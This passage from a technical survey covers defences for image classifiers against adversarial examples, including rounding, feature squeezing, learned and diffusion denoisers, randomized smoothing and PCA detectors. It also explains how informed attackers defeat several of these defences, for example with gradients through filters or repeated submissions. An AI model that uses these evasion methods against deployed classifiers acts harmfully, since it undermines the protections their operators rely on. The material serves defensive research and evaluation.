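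Rounding works much less well on photographs, because they have pixels at every brightness. With three bits, the levels are 1/7 = 0.143 apart. A change of 0.031 disappears if the pixel was well inside a rounding interval, but if the pixel was close to a boundary, the change pushes it to the next level and grows to 0.143. When brightness values are spread evenly, about 22% of pixels cross a boundary, and 22% of 0.143 is 0.031, so on average rounding doesn't reduce the perturbation and only makes it noisier. This fits the CIFAR-10 results of Gu and colleagues, where rounding to five or six bits seldom brought accuracy to 30% and never above 48.2%. Their own explanation is that the images' resolution is too low to withstand the rounding.

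According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), rounding worked best in tests against L2 and L-infinity attacks and less well against L0 attacks, while smoothing worked against L0 attacks. An L0 attack may turn a pixel from black to white, which rounding cannot undo.

### Comparing predictions before and after the filter

A filter can also help detect adversarial examples. In *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) classify an image, filter it, classify it again, and flag it if the two labels differ. The method relies on clean images usually keeping their labels under mild filtering, while adversarial examples tend to lose the labels the attacker gave them. It needs no threshold on the predictions, and the second label is a guess at the correct one.

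To choose a filter, they tried averaging masks of different shapes and sizes on about 2,000 detailed ImageNet photographs, using the fast gradient sign method to make the adversarial examples. A box mask averages every pixel in the square, and a cross mask averages only the middle row and column. Precision is the share of flagged images that really are adversarial. The last column can be calculated from the two before it if clean and adversarial images are equally common.

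| Mask | Pixels averaged | Detection rate | Precision | Implied false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 cross | 5 | 56% | 91% | 6% |
| 5×5 cross | 9 | 84% | 92% | 7% |
| 7×7 cross | 13 | 90% | 86% | 15% |
| 9×9 cross | 17 | 91% | 80% | 22% |
| 3×3 box | 9 | 74% | 88% | 10% |
| 5×5 box | 25 | 92% | 82% | 20% |
| 7×7 box | 49 | 92% | 74% | 32% |
| 9×9 box | 81 | 93% | 66% | 48% |

Enlarging the box filter from 5×5 to 9×9 raises the detection rate by less than two percentage points and more than doubles the false alarms. The filter's shape also matters. The 5×5 cross detects more adversarial images than the 3×3 box, with fewer false alarms, although both average nine pixels.

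Liang and colleagues also varied the number of intervals for rounding. On MNIST, with a perturbation of 0.2 per pixel, four intervals gave a detection rate of 93% and five gave 13%. The difference is probably due to the width of the intervals. Four intervals are each 0.25 wide, so a black pixel raised by 0.2 stays in the lowest interval and is rounded back to black. Five intervals are each 0.2 wide, so the same pixel reaches the next interval and rounding doesn't remove the perturbation. A rounding filter tuned to one perturbation size can therefore fail abruptly at another.

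Since no single setting suited both datasets, they adjust the filter to the image's entropy, H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i, where p_i is the share of pixels at brightness level i. An image that is half black and half white has an entropy of 1, and one that uses all 256 levels equally has an entropy of 8. The method rounds to two intervals when the entropy is below 4, four when it is between 4 and 5, and six when it is above 5. Above 5, it then also smooths with the 7×7 cross and keeps, for each pixel, whichever value, rounded or smoothed, is closer to the original.

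This filter detected 95.0% of 21,673 adversarial examples made by attackers unaware of the defence, with a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. The label after filtering was correct in 94% of the detected cases. However, most of the images in these totals are MNIST digits. On ImageNet with GoogLeNet and a perturbation of one brightness level, the detection rate was 90% and the false-alarm rate about 9%. Detection fell to 79% with a perturbation of two levels.

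Some false alarms come from ambiguous images. GoogLeNet labelled one photograph of mixed fruit "pineapple" with only 20% confidence, with "lemon" second at 11%. Filtering made "lemon" the top label, so the detector flagged a clean image. Liang and colleagues suggest comparing the top five classes in such cases.

In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) compare the full class probabilities instead of the labels. They call their filters squeezers because each maps many different images to the same one, leaving an attacker fewer to choose from. The detector classifies the original image, a version with reduced bit depth and a median-filtered version. For each pair of versions, it adds up the absolute differences between their class probabilities. It flags the image if the largest sum exceeds a threshold.

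Suppose the classifier gives "cat" and "dog" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 on a clean image, and 0.90 and 0.10 after squeezing. The score is the sum of the two changes, 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1. An adversarial image that goes from 0.10 and 0.90 to 0.80 and 0.20 scores 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. The highest possible score is 2, and a threshold of about 0.31 worked best on MNIST. The detector can also flag an image when squeezing greatly lowers the classifier's confidence but leaves the label the same, which comparing labels would miss.

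Xu and colleagues report detection rates of 98% on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with a false-alarm rate of around 5%, against eleven attacks by an attacker unaware of the defence. They claim that the defence makes an adaptive attack considerably harder, but not that it guarantees protection against one. Liang and colleagues object that tuning the threshold requires adversarial examples, so the threshold may not suit a new attack, model or dataset.

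In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tried a simpler test on CIFAR-10. They squared every pixel, applied a slight Gaussian blur and took the square root of the result. This averages neighbouring pixels but favours bright ones. For example, two pixels of 0.2 and 0.8 have a plain mean of 0.5, but averaging their squares and taking the root gives 0.58. The filtered image "often" no longer fooled the network, so a change of label could reveal the attack. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe the experiment as preliminary and give no detection rate.

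### JPEG, total variation and quilting

Other fixed filters are meant to remove the perturbation while keeping more of the image than a blur does. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) tests JPEG compression, total variation minimisation, image quilting, three-bit rounding and random cropping. The cropping defence averages the classifier's predictions over several random crops, which move the perturbation from where the attacker placed it.

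JPEG compression, which Dziugaite and colleagues proposed as a defence in 2016, divides the image into 8×8 blocks. It describes each block as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine, then rounds the strength of each pattern, usually more roughly for the finer ones. The paper uses a quality setting of 75 out of 100. As with bit-depth reduction, the rounding can enlarge a perturbation instead of removing it. If strengths round to the nearest ten, a perturbation that raises one from 11 to 14 disappears because both round to 10, but one that raises it from 14 to 17 becomes a change of 10, from 10 to 20.

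Total variation is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of 10, 10, 10, 90, 90 has a total variation of 80, and a small perturbation to 13, 7, 13, 87, 93 raises it to 92. The defence keeps a random selection of pixels and searches for an image with low total variation that still agrees with them. A mean filter softens sharp edges, but minimising total variation does not favour this, because a gradual ramp of 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 also has a total variation of 80.

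Image quilting rebuilds the input from small patches of clean images. For each part of the input, it looks up similar patches in a library, picks one and joins it to the neighbouring patches. None of the attacker's pixels reach the classifier, but the attacker still influences which patches the defence picks and can try to make it pick ones that lead the classifier to the wrong label.

These filters mask gradients. The survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) notes that a neural network can approximate the transformations, as in backward-pass approximation. An attacker can handle the random choices by averaging over many draws. The survey also describes a defence that uses a large set of weak transformations, including JPEG noise, swirls, zooms and colour changes. The same attack applies, although averaging over a larger set takes more computation.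 A defender who uses any of these filters should therefore assume that an attacker can get a usable gradient through it.

### When the attacker knows the filter

Carlini and Wagner tested Li and Li's 3×3 mean filter with the C and W attack. When the attacker was unaware of the filter, blurring undid 80% of low-confidence adversarial examples, which had a mean L2 distortion of 2.05. The same attacker could get past the blur with high-confidence examples, but these needed three times the distortion.

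A fully informed attacker has a much easier task. A convolutional layer computes weighted sums over small windows, and a mean filter is such a layer with every weight fixed at 1/9. The filter and the classifier F together are simply a network with one more layer:

F′(x) = F(blur(x))

Carlini and Wagner ran their attack on F′, and the mean distortion did not increase at all compared with the unprotected classifier.

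The attack gets around the filter by using the gradient through the filter. Consider a single row of pixels and a filter that averages each pixel with its two neighbours. Suppose the target's score rises by 3, −1 and 4 per unit of brightness in three neighbouring filtered pixels. Without a filter, the attacker would darken the middle pixel, because its gradient is −1. With the filter, brightening the middle input pixel raises all three filtered pixels by a third as much, so its gradient is (3 − 1 + 4)/3 = 2, and the attacker brightens it. The filter smooths the gradient the same way it smooths the image, so gradient descent produces coarse perturbations that the blur cannot remove. Blurring would still help if classifiers resisted coarse perturbations better than fine ones, but the unchanged distortion is no evidence that they do.

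He, Wei and colleagues (2017) did the same for feature squeezing in *Adversarial Example Defenses*. They attacked each squeezer on its own and then the combined detector, using images the classifier had labelled correctly and counting any wrong label as a success. Every attack in the table succeeded on all the images. The figures are mean L2 distortions, and a dash means no result was reported for that setting.

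| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| 2×2 median filter | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| 3×3 median filter | 1.29 | – |
| 5×5 median filter | 0.61 | – |
| Rounding to three bits | 1.43 | 0.945 |
| Rounding to one bit | 3.86 | – |
| Detector with both squeezers | 4.76 | 0.601 |

The median filter adds almost no protection, and a large one makes the classifier easier to fool, probably because it erodes thin pen strokes. To attack it, He et al. treated the filter as part of the network and optimised through it. Rounding has no useful gradient, so they attacked the network without rounding, checked whether the classifier mislabelled the rounded version of each intermediate image, and restarted from many random points. For the combined detector, they took gradients from the original and median-filtered versions and used the rounded version only to check the score.

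Rounding raised the distortion needed, but probably by less than the table shows. The classifier gives almost the same probabilities to all three versions of an image that gets past the combined detector, so the image should nearly always fool the classifier after three-bit rounding too. The distortion needed to beat rounding alone on CIFAR-10 should then be no more than about 0.601, and the figure of 0.945 reflects a poor search. He and colleagues also tried a more sophisticated method that searches over rounded images directly. It always succeeded on MNIST, but at one bit its mean distortion was 7.49, almost twice that of the simpler attack, so testing with this method alone would have made the defence look much stronger than it is.

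On MNIST, the combined detector is harder to fool than either squeezer alone, because the attacker has to fool the classifier on every version of the image at once. Distortion rises about threefold on both datasets. Whether this helps depends on the images. On MNIST, a distortion of 4.76 is a typical change of 43 brightness levels per pixel, which people can see, although He and colleagues call it very small. On CIFAR-10, a distortion of 0.601 is a typical change of less than three levels. The adversarial CIFAR-10 images also had a lower mean detector score than the clean ones (0.168 against 0.225), so a stricter threshold would not have separated them.

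Two groups tested their own filters against attackers who knew about them and reported more resistance. Hendrycks and Gimpel say that an attacker who anticipates their square-and-blur step needs 35% more L2 distortion on average, which would be hard to notice on a CIFAR-10 image. Liang and colleagues report that an adaptive C and W attack on MNIST succeeded only 67% of the time. As they describe it, the attack checks whether each candidate keeps the same label after filtering, but does not use the filter to guide the search. Their filter rounds simple images such as digits to two levels, which is essentially the one-bit rounding that He and colleagues beat on every image with random restarts. The 67% is therefore better read as a minimum success rate for an informed attacker.

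### Newer detectors that alter the image and compare

Researchers still build detectors on this principle. *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 detector by Ryu and Choi that compares entropy before and after bit-depth reduction. The paper's own detector slides a dark square across the image instead of blurring it, classifies the image at each position, and averages the entropy of the class probabilities. It flags the image as adversarial if the average is high. If the classifier stays confident when part of the image is covered, with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03, the entropy is 0.19. If the probabilities move to 0.6 and 0.4, the entropy is 0.97.

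On CIFAR-10, the detector's accuracy was above 62% in most cases and reached 96.5% at best. Guessing would give 50% on a balanced set of clean and adversarial images, so 62% is weak. The nine attacks tested, including the fast gradient sign method and PGD, are standard ones that target the classifier without accounting for the mask, so the results apply only to an attacker who is unaware of it.

Li and colleagues attribute the hesitation to adversarial examples lying close to decision boundaries. Low-confidence examples do, but high-confidence ones do not and may therefore escape detection. An attacker who knows about the detector could also lower the average entropy directly, because covering one part of an image leaves the gradient for the rest intact. A convincing test of the detector would include both high-confidence examples and this direct attack.

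## Learned denoisers and added noise

A fixed filter blurs a thin pen stroke as much as a perturbation of the same shape. A learned denoiser is a neural network trained on many images, so what it removes can depend on the picture. It can keep a one-pixel line in a drawing of a fence and remove the same line from a patch of sky. It can also remove coarse perturbations that a blur lets through, if its training covered what belongs there.

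### A denoiser guided by the classifier

In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) trained a denoiser to protect Inception v3 on ImageNet by giving it adversarial images and penalising every pixel that differed from the clean original. The network estimates the perturbation, and the defence subtracts that estimate from the input. When the attack changed pixels by up to 16 levels out of 255, the denoiser cut the average error per pixel by more than 60%, from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8%. The remaining perturbation grew from layer to layer inside the classifier, and at the top layer its effect was almost as large as that of the untreated perturbation.

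Liao and colleagues therefore changed the loss. Their guided denoiser compares what the classifier computes from the denoised image x̂ with what it computes from the clean image x:

L = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖

Here f_l gives the values at layer l, and the norm adds up the absolute differences. The classifier's weights stay fixed. Suppose the score for "dog" rises by 30 per unit of brightness in one pixel and by 1 in another. A denoiser that leaves an error of 0.02 in the first pixel shifts the score by 0.6, while one that leaves an error of 0.1 in the second shifts it by only 0.1. The first denoiser has the lower pixel loss, but the second has the lower guided loss.

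The table gives Inception v3's accuracy on ImageNet. The columns give the L-infinity limit, in brightness levels, and the network the attacker used to make the examples.

| Denoiser's loss | Clean | Inception v3, 4 | Inception v3, 16 | Other network, 4 | Other network, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No denoiser | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| Pixels | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
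| Top convolutional layer | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Logits | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |
| Classification error | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 74.5% | 71.1% |

The logit version lowers accuracy on clean images by only half a percentage point. It also helped a classifier that was not used to train it, raising a ResNet's accuracy from 38.4% to 71.7% on the examples made for Inception v3 at 16 levels. Pixel for pixel, its output images are further from the clean images than the adversarial images are. The denoiser removes some of the perturbation and adds changes of its own that push the classifier back towards the right label.

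These tests were easy in one respect, because Liao and colleagues tested the denoiser on the same two attacks they had trained it on, the fast gradient sign method and its iterative version. With the classification loss, accuracy was higher on adversarial images with perturbations of 4 levels than on clean images, which suggests that the denoiser had partly learned to recognise those attacks. A version of the defence finished first of 107 teams in a public competition in 2017, where it faced attacks submitted by other teams, but those teams could not design their attacks against this denoiser. Liao and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the attacks they call "white-box" come from an attacker unaware of the defence.

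Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked the denoiser and classifier as a single network. The denoiser has a usable gradient and no random step, so ordinary PGD worked. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0% at an L-infinity limit of 4/255, and every targeted attack succeeded. They also attacked pixel deflection, which randomly replaces some pixels with nearby ones and then denoises the result, so this attack needed backward-pass approximation. It reduced accuracy to 0% at the same limit.

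### Pulling the input towards clean data

A defender can avoid tuning a denoiser to particular attacks by training it only on clean images. Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, assume that natural images fill only a tiny, connected part of the space of possible pixel values, and that adversarial examples lie outside it. They learn the shape of that region with an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. It reproduces images like those in its training set well and others badly.

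MagNet uses autoencoders in two ways. Its detectors reject an input if an autoencoder's output differs from it by more than a threshold set on clean images. Its reformer replaces each accepted input with an autoencoder's output before the classifier labels it. The detectors are meant to catch large perturbations, and the reformer to correct small ones.

Another detector compares the classifier's probabilities before and after the autoencoder, but softmax can hide the difference. If the logits are 20 and 10 before and 14 and 10 after, the top probability falls only from 1.00 to 0.98. Dividing the logits by a "temperature" of 10 before softmax makes the change much clearer, from 0.73 to 0.60.

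Against an attacker who knew the classifier but not the defence, MagNet either classified correctly or refused to classify more than 99% of MNIST examples for nine of ten attacks. An attacker who knew the reformer's parameters fooled it every time. Meng and Chen considered this unavoidable, so they relied on secrecy. They trained several autoencoders together, with a loss term that rewarded differences between them, and picked one at random for each use. Accuracy against the C and W attack then rose from 0% to 80% when the attacker knew everything except the parameters.

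Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested that claim in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*. They trained 32 autoencoders and searched for images that fooled the classifier through all of them without being flagged by their detectors. To leave a margin for error, they set these detectors to flag 1% of clean images, whereas MagNet's flag 0.1%. They then sent the images to a separately trained MagNet.

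| Dataset | Success against MagNet | Mean L2 distortion, no defence | Mean L2 distortion, MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Hiding the parameters achieved little because autoencoders trained for the same job on similar data make similar mistakes. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) reports that MagNet is also less effective on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against attacks that keep the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) small. These attacks require no knowledge of the defence.

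APE-GAN, a related defence, trains a network to turn adversarial images back into clean ones. Carlini and Wagner also tested this denoiser on images built to defeat it. The attack made the denoiser enlarge the perturbations, so the images' mean distance from the originals rose from 4.3 before denoising to 5.8 afterwards.

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, went further and let none of the attacker's pixels reach the classifier. They first train a generator G, a network that turns a short list of random numbers z into a realistic image. Given an input x, the defence searches for the z that minimises

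‖G(z) − x‖²

and gives the classifier G(z) instead of x. The search takes 200 steps of gradient descent from each of ten random starting points, because a single start often ends in a poor match. More steps reproduce clean images more faithfully. After a certain number, though, they also start to reproduce the perturbation, so accuracy under attack falls.

On MNIST, Samangouei and colleagues report 92% to 99% accuracy against a C and W attack by a fully informed attacker, depending on the classifier. Two of their results cast doubt on that test. First, the same attack left undefended classifiers with 3% to 14% accuracy, although a properly tuned C and W attack fools such a classifier on every image. Second, the fast gradient sign method, with pixel changes of 0.3, did less damage when the attacker had full knowledge than when the attacker did not. One MNIST classifier kept 98.8% accuracy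 when the attacker used the defence's gradient and about 92% when the attacker transferred examples from another network. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, the same comparison gave 88% and at most 59%. This is a sign of masked gradients, because the gradient through the 200 search steps was probably useless.

Athalye and colleagues found images that Defense-GAN's generator can produce and that look like a given digit, but that the classifier mislabels. A perfect search would leave these images unchanged, but the actual search alters them, which happens to help the defence. A further attack using backward-pass approximation succeeded on 45% of MNIST images. Defense-GAN was the one defence in their 2018 study that they broke only partly. PixelDefend, which moves an image towards one to which a learned model assigns a higher probability, did worse. Their attack reduced its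 accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a claimed 46% to 9% at an L-infinity limit of 0.031.

### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model learns to generate images by reversing the gradual addition of noise. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), Nie, Guo and colleagues use one as a denoiser and call the method DiffPure. It has three steps:

1. Shrink the input slightly and add Gaussian noise: x_t = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε, where ε is random and a falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level t rises.
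2. Run the reverse process from level t back to zero. At each step, the model estimates the noise in the current image and removes a little of it.
3. Give the result to the classifier.

The main choice is how much noise to add. Too little leaves the perturbation in place, but too much erases the picture, and the model then generates a plausible image of something else. For CIFAR-10 and an L-infinity limit of 8/255, Nie and colleagues stop a tenth of the way through the noise schedule. At that point a is about 0.90, equivalent to noise with a standard deviation of about 43 brightness levels. The perturbation is at most 8 levels, so the noise hides it in any single pixel.

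The noise hides much less over the whole image. A change of 8 levels in each of the 3,072 values has an L2 length of 8 × √3,072 = 443 levels. The noise has a standard deviation of 43 levels along any one direction, so the perturbation is about ten times as large as the typical noise along its own direction. The noise step alone therefore cannot erase a full-strength L-infinity perturbation. The defence depends on how the reverse process treats what is left, which an informed attacker can influence.

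Nie and colleagues reported about 71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at an L-infinity limit of 8/255, and about 41% on ImageNet at a limit of 4/255. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), Lee and Kim used PGD, averaging gradients over many random draws and approximating the gradient through the reverse process more closely. CIFAR-10 accuracy fell to about 47% at the same 8/255 limit.

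An attack using backward-pass approximation would have missed this weakness. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares how different purifiers change clean images. Mean filters, Gaussian filters and JPEG barely change them, so the approximation suits these purifiers. Diffusion models change even clean images substantially, so the approximate gradient doesn't match the real one. If an attack using the approximation fails, that is therefore weak evidence that a diffusion defence works, and the evaluator needs the true gradient or something close to it. The paper also finds that purifiers mostly smooth the perturbation into a weaker, more uniform change and rarely restore the clean image.

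*DiffBreak* (2025), by Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, argues that even the lower figures overstate the defence's robustness. It reports errors in the gradient code used in earlier tests, and objects that those tests purified each adversarial image only once. Because the defence is random, an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly and may get a different result. An image that gets through 20% of the time has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% chance of getting through at least once in ten attempts. A majority vote over several purified copies restores some robustness, but the paper also describes an attack that defeats the vote.

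*NADD* (2026) proposes a purifier based on amplified noise and, following Lee and Kim, tests it with PGD averaged over 20 random draws. It rejects hiding the diffusion model's gradient from the attacker, which one earlier defence relied on. Defenders should check that published figures come from tests of this kind before comparing them, because an accuracy near 70% under the older tests may correspond to less than 50% under the newer ones.

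Random noise without a diffusion model gives even less protection against an informed attacker. Meng and Chen considered using noise as a reformer but preferred the autoencoder, because noise damages clean and adversarial images alike. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests image defences for AI agents that look at web-shop pages. With light noise, accuracy was 39.6% when the attacker did not know of the defence and 12.1% when the attacker did. With JPEG compression, it fell from 40.0% to 8.3%. The test used only 60 pages and noticeable perturbations, so the exact figures are uncertain, but both drops are large.

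### Noise that gives a proof

Randomized smoothing uses noise differently. It makes no attempt to remove the perturbation, and it proves that no perturbation below a certain L2 size can change the label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the standard form of the proof in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The defence adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. If that label has a probability of at least p on a noisy copy, with p above one half, the result cannot change within an L2 radius of

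R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p), the inverse of the normal distribution function, is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33, so R = 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16.

The formula comes from the classifier that is easiest to attack among all those that label 99% of the noisy copies "cat". That classifier has a straight boundary between "cat" and everything else. Noise crosses it 1% of the time, so the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the image, which is a distance of 1.16 here. If an attacker moves the image less than 1.16 towards the boundary, more than half of the noisy copies stay on the "cat" side, and "cat" still wins the vote. With any other boundary, the attacker has to move the image at least as far. The proof holds however the attacker searches, so masked gradients cannot inflate the result.

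In practice, the defender does not know p and has to estimate a safe lower bound from a finite number of copies. Even if every copy gets the same label, the number of copies limits the radius. The table assumes 99.9% confidence and σ = 0.5.

| Copies, all with the same label | Lower bound on p | Certified L2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 1.23 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

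More noise increases the radius for a given p, but it also obscures the image, which lowers p. The defender has to choose σ based on the perturbation size they want to defend against, and usually loses some accuracy on clean images.

The certificate covers only the majority vote, and it holds only with the stated confidence. A certified label is stable but can still be wrong, so papers report certified accuracy, the share of images that get the right label and a large enough radius.

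It also covers only small L2 distances. A full L-infinity perturbation of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 has an L2 distortion of 1.7, which is outside a radius of 1.16. That radius does guarantee safety against any change of up to about 5 brightness levels per value on CIFAR-10, but only about half a level on a 299 by 299 photograph. A rotation or a bright sticker can easily exceed the radius without making the object harder for a person to recognise.

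An ordinary classifier gets a small certified radius or none, because it wasn't trained on such noisy images and its labels vary from one noisy copy to another. Cohen and colleagues trained their classifier on noisy images and certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 limit of 0.5. Salman, Sun and colleagues, in *Denoised Smoothing* (2020), instead placed a trained denoiser D in front of an existing classifier F and took the vote over F(D(x + ε)). The denoiser makes the labels agree more often across noisy copies, which increases the certified radius. The proof treats D and F together as one classifier, so it holds even if the denoiser can be fooled.

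In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues showed that an off-the-shelf diffusion model can serve as the denoiser, with one denoising step for each noisy copy. They certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 limit of 0.5, which was 30 percentage points above the earlier denoised smoothing. Part of the gain probably comes from a stronger classifier. The guarantee is strong but covers only very small changes. A distortion of 0.5, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, changes each value by only a third of a brightness level.

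### Correcting a flagged image by attacking it again

A defender who already has a detector can try to recover the correct label without cleaning the image. In *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) attack each flagged image to lower the score of its current label. When the label changes, they return the new one. If an image of a cat lies just over the boundary into "dog", the smallest change that removes the "dog" label usually restores "cat".

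This recovered at least 91% of labels for seven untargeted attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It recovered almost all labels for C and W examples on CIFAR-10. Morimoto and colleagues cite recovery rates of 73% for MagNet's autoencoder and 28% for a Gaussian blur on that task, but those figures come from an earlier paper that used different images and trained weights.

The method works badly when the nearest decision boundary leads to another wrong class. For targeted examples made with the fast gradient sign method on CIFAR-10, it recovered 96% when the target was the classifier's second choice and 12% when it was the fifth. Those fifth-choice examples had a mean L2 distortion of 9.2, compared with 0.27 for C and W, where recovery stayed above 84%. Morimoto and colleagues tested only attackers unaware of the correction step. An attacker who knew about it could choose a target whose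 nearest neighbour is another wrong class, or use high-confidence examples.

The detector can also introduce errors by flagging a clean image that was classified correctly, because the re-attack then changes the right label to a wrong one. With one detector on CIFAR-10, this happened to 13% of clean images. A defender should therefore use the corrected label only where a wrong guess is no worse than refusing to classify the image.

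### Computing cost

Learned defences add far more computation than a 3×3 mean filter. On a 299×299 colour image, the filter takes about 2.4 million multiplications, less than a tenth of a percent of the roughly 5.7 billion that Inception v3 uses to classify the same image.

| Defence | Extra work for each image |
|---|---|
| 3×3 mean filter | Nine multiplications per value |
| Guided denoiser | One pass through a second network |
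| MagNet | One pass through each autoencoder, plus extra classifications for some detectors |
| Defense-GAN | 2,000 gradient steps through the generator |
| Diffusion purification | One pass per reverse step, up to several hundred |
| Smoothing with a certificate | Up to 100,000 classifications, each with a denoising pass if there is a denoiser |

*Keep It Real* (2025) calls this heavy computation a major drawback of diffusion defences. It affects testing as well as use, because an attacker has to compute gradients through all the reverse steps, average them over many random draws and repeat this for every step of the attack. *NADD* notes that this takes significant computing resources. An evaluator who reduces the computation by using fewer draws or a rougher gradient gets a weaker attack.

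## Flagging or filtering images with principal component analysis

PCA can identify the directions in which clean images hardly vary. A defender can flag an image that has unusual content in those directions, or delete that content before classification. Both uses assume that attackers put much of their perturbation there. Checking a CIFAR-10 image this way takes fewer than two million multiplications, which is much less computation than a denoising network needs.

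### Components and whitening

PCA starts by subtracting the average training image μ from every image x. It then computes the covariance matrix, which has one row and one column for each pixel value:

C = average of (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ

The diagonal entries give the variance of each pixel. The other entries show how strongly two pixels rise and fall together. PCA decomposes this matrix as

C = U Λ Uᵀ

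The columns of U are the components, which are patterns of length one at right angles to each other. The diagonal matrix Λ holds the variance of clean images along each component, from largest to smallest. An image x's coefficient for a component is the dot product of that component with x − μ, and it measures how much of the pattern the image contains.

If two neighbouring pixels each have a variance of 1 and the correlation between them is 0.9, the first component is (0.71, 0.71), where both pixels brighten together, and its variance is 1.9. The second is (0.71, −0.71), where one pixel brightens as the other darkens, and its variance is 0.1. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar brightness, so the leading components are mostly broad, smooth patterns and the minor ones are mostly fine, alternating patterns.

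Whitening divides each coefficient by its standard deviation on clean images:

z = Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ (x − μ)

Whitened coefficients all have a variance of one on clean data, so a defender can compare them directly. Suppose a perturbation shifts an image by 0.02 along a component with a clean standard deviation of 0.001. The whitened coefficient changes by 0.02/0.001 = 20, far outside the normal range. The same shift along a component with a standard deviation of 2 changes the whitened coefficient by only 0.01, which is too small to notice.

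A detector can summarise one image's many minor coefficients by their variance. The table shows four of these coefficients, each with a standard deviation of 0.001 across clean images, before and after a perturbation moves each by 0.02.

| Image | Whitened coefficients | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.8, −0.6, 0.3, −0.9 | 0.47 |
| Shifted up and down in turn | 20.8, −20.6, 20.3, −20.9 | 426 |
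| All shifted up | 20.8, 19.4, 20.3, 19.1 | 0.47 |

The last row shows that variance misses a shift that moves every coefficient equally, because it measures only the spread around the average. An ordinary attack is unlikely to produce such a shift, but an informed attacker could aim for one. The average of the squared coefficients does reveal the shift, rising from about 0.5 to 396 in that row. The sum of these squares over all components is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the average image, which some activation-based detectors also use.

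### A detector that measures the minor coefficients

Hendrycks and Gimpel used the variance of the minor coefficients as the only feature of a detector. A defender can build it in five steps:

1. Subtract the average from the clean training images, compute C, and decompose it into U and Λ.
2. Whiten each new image with the formula above.
3. Keep only the coefficients from a fixed position to the end.
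4. Compute the variance of those coefficients.
5. Flag the image if the variance exceeds a threshold, such as the value that only 1% of held-out clean images exceed.

Hendrycks and Gimpel report AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, so the 1% in the last step is only an example. They tested MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, whose photographs are 64 by 64 pixels.

| Dataset | Coefficients per image | First one used | Number used | AUROC, fast gradient sign | AUROC, iterative attack |
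|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 700th | 85 | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 2,500th | 573 | 100% | 92.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 12,288 | 10,000th | 2,289 | 100% | 92.4% |

The fast gradient sign method used a step of ten brightness levels out of 255, and the iterative attack used steps of one level. Hendrycks and Gimpel kept an adversarial image only if the classifier gave a randomly chosen target class a probability above 50%. Every fast-gradient image had a variance more than ten standard deviations from the clean average. On MNIST, the gap exceeded ten billion standard deviations, which is large enough that a defender should look for an artefact.

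The detector's training set needs more images than there are values in each image, because otherwise some components have zero variance and whitening divides by zero. Even with enough images, some components can have almost no variance, so many implementations add a small constant to Λ before dividing. The threshold should come from clean images outside the training set, since PCA fits the training set slightly too well.

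PCA also needs a lot of memory for large images. A colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so the covariance matrix for images of that size has 72 billion entries and takes up nearly 290 gigabytes in 32-bit arithmetic.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to evade their own detector. Let v be the variance of the minor coefficients in the adversarial image, μ_v the average variance for clean images, and σ_v its standard deviation. They added two penalties to the attack's loss:

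−log(μ_v + σ_v − v) − log(v − μ_v + σ_v)

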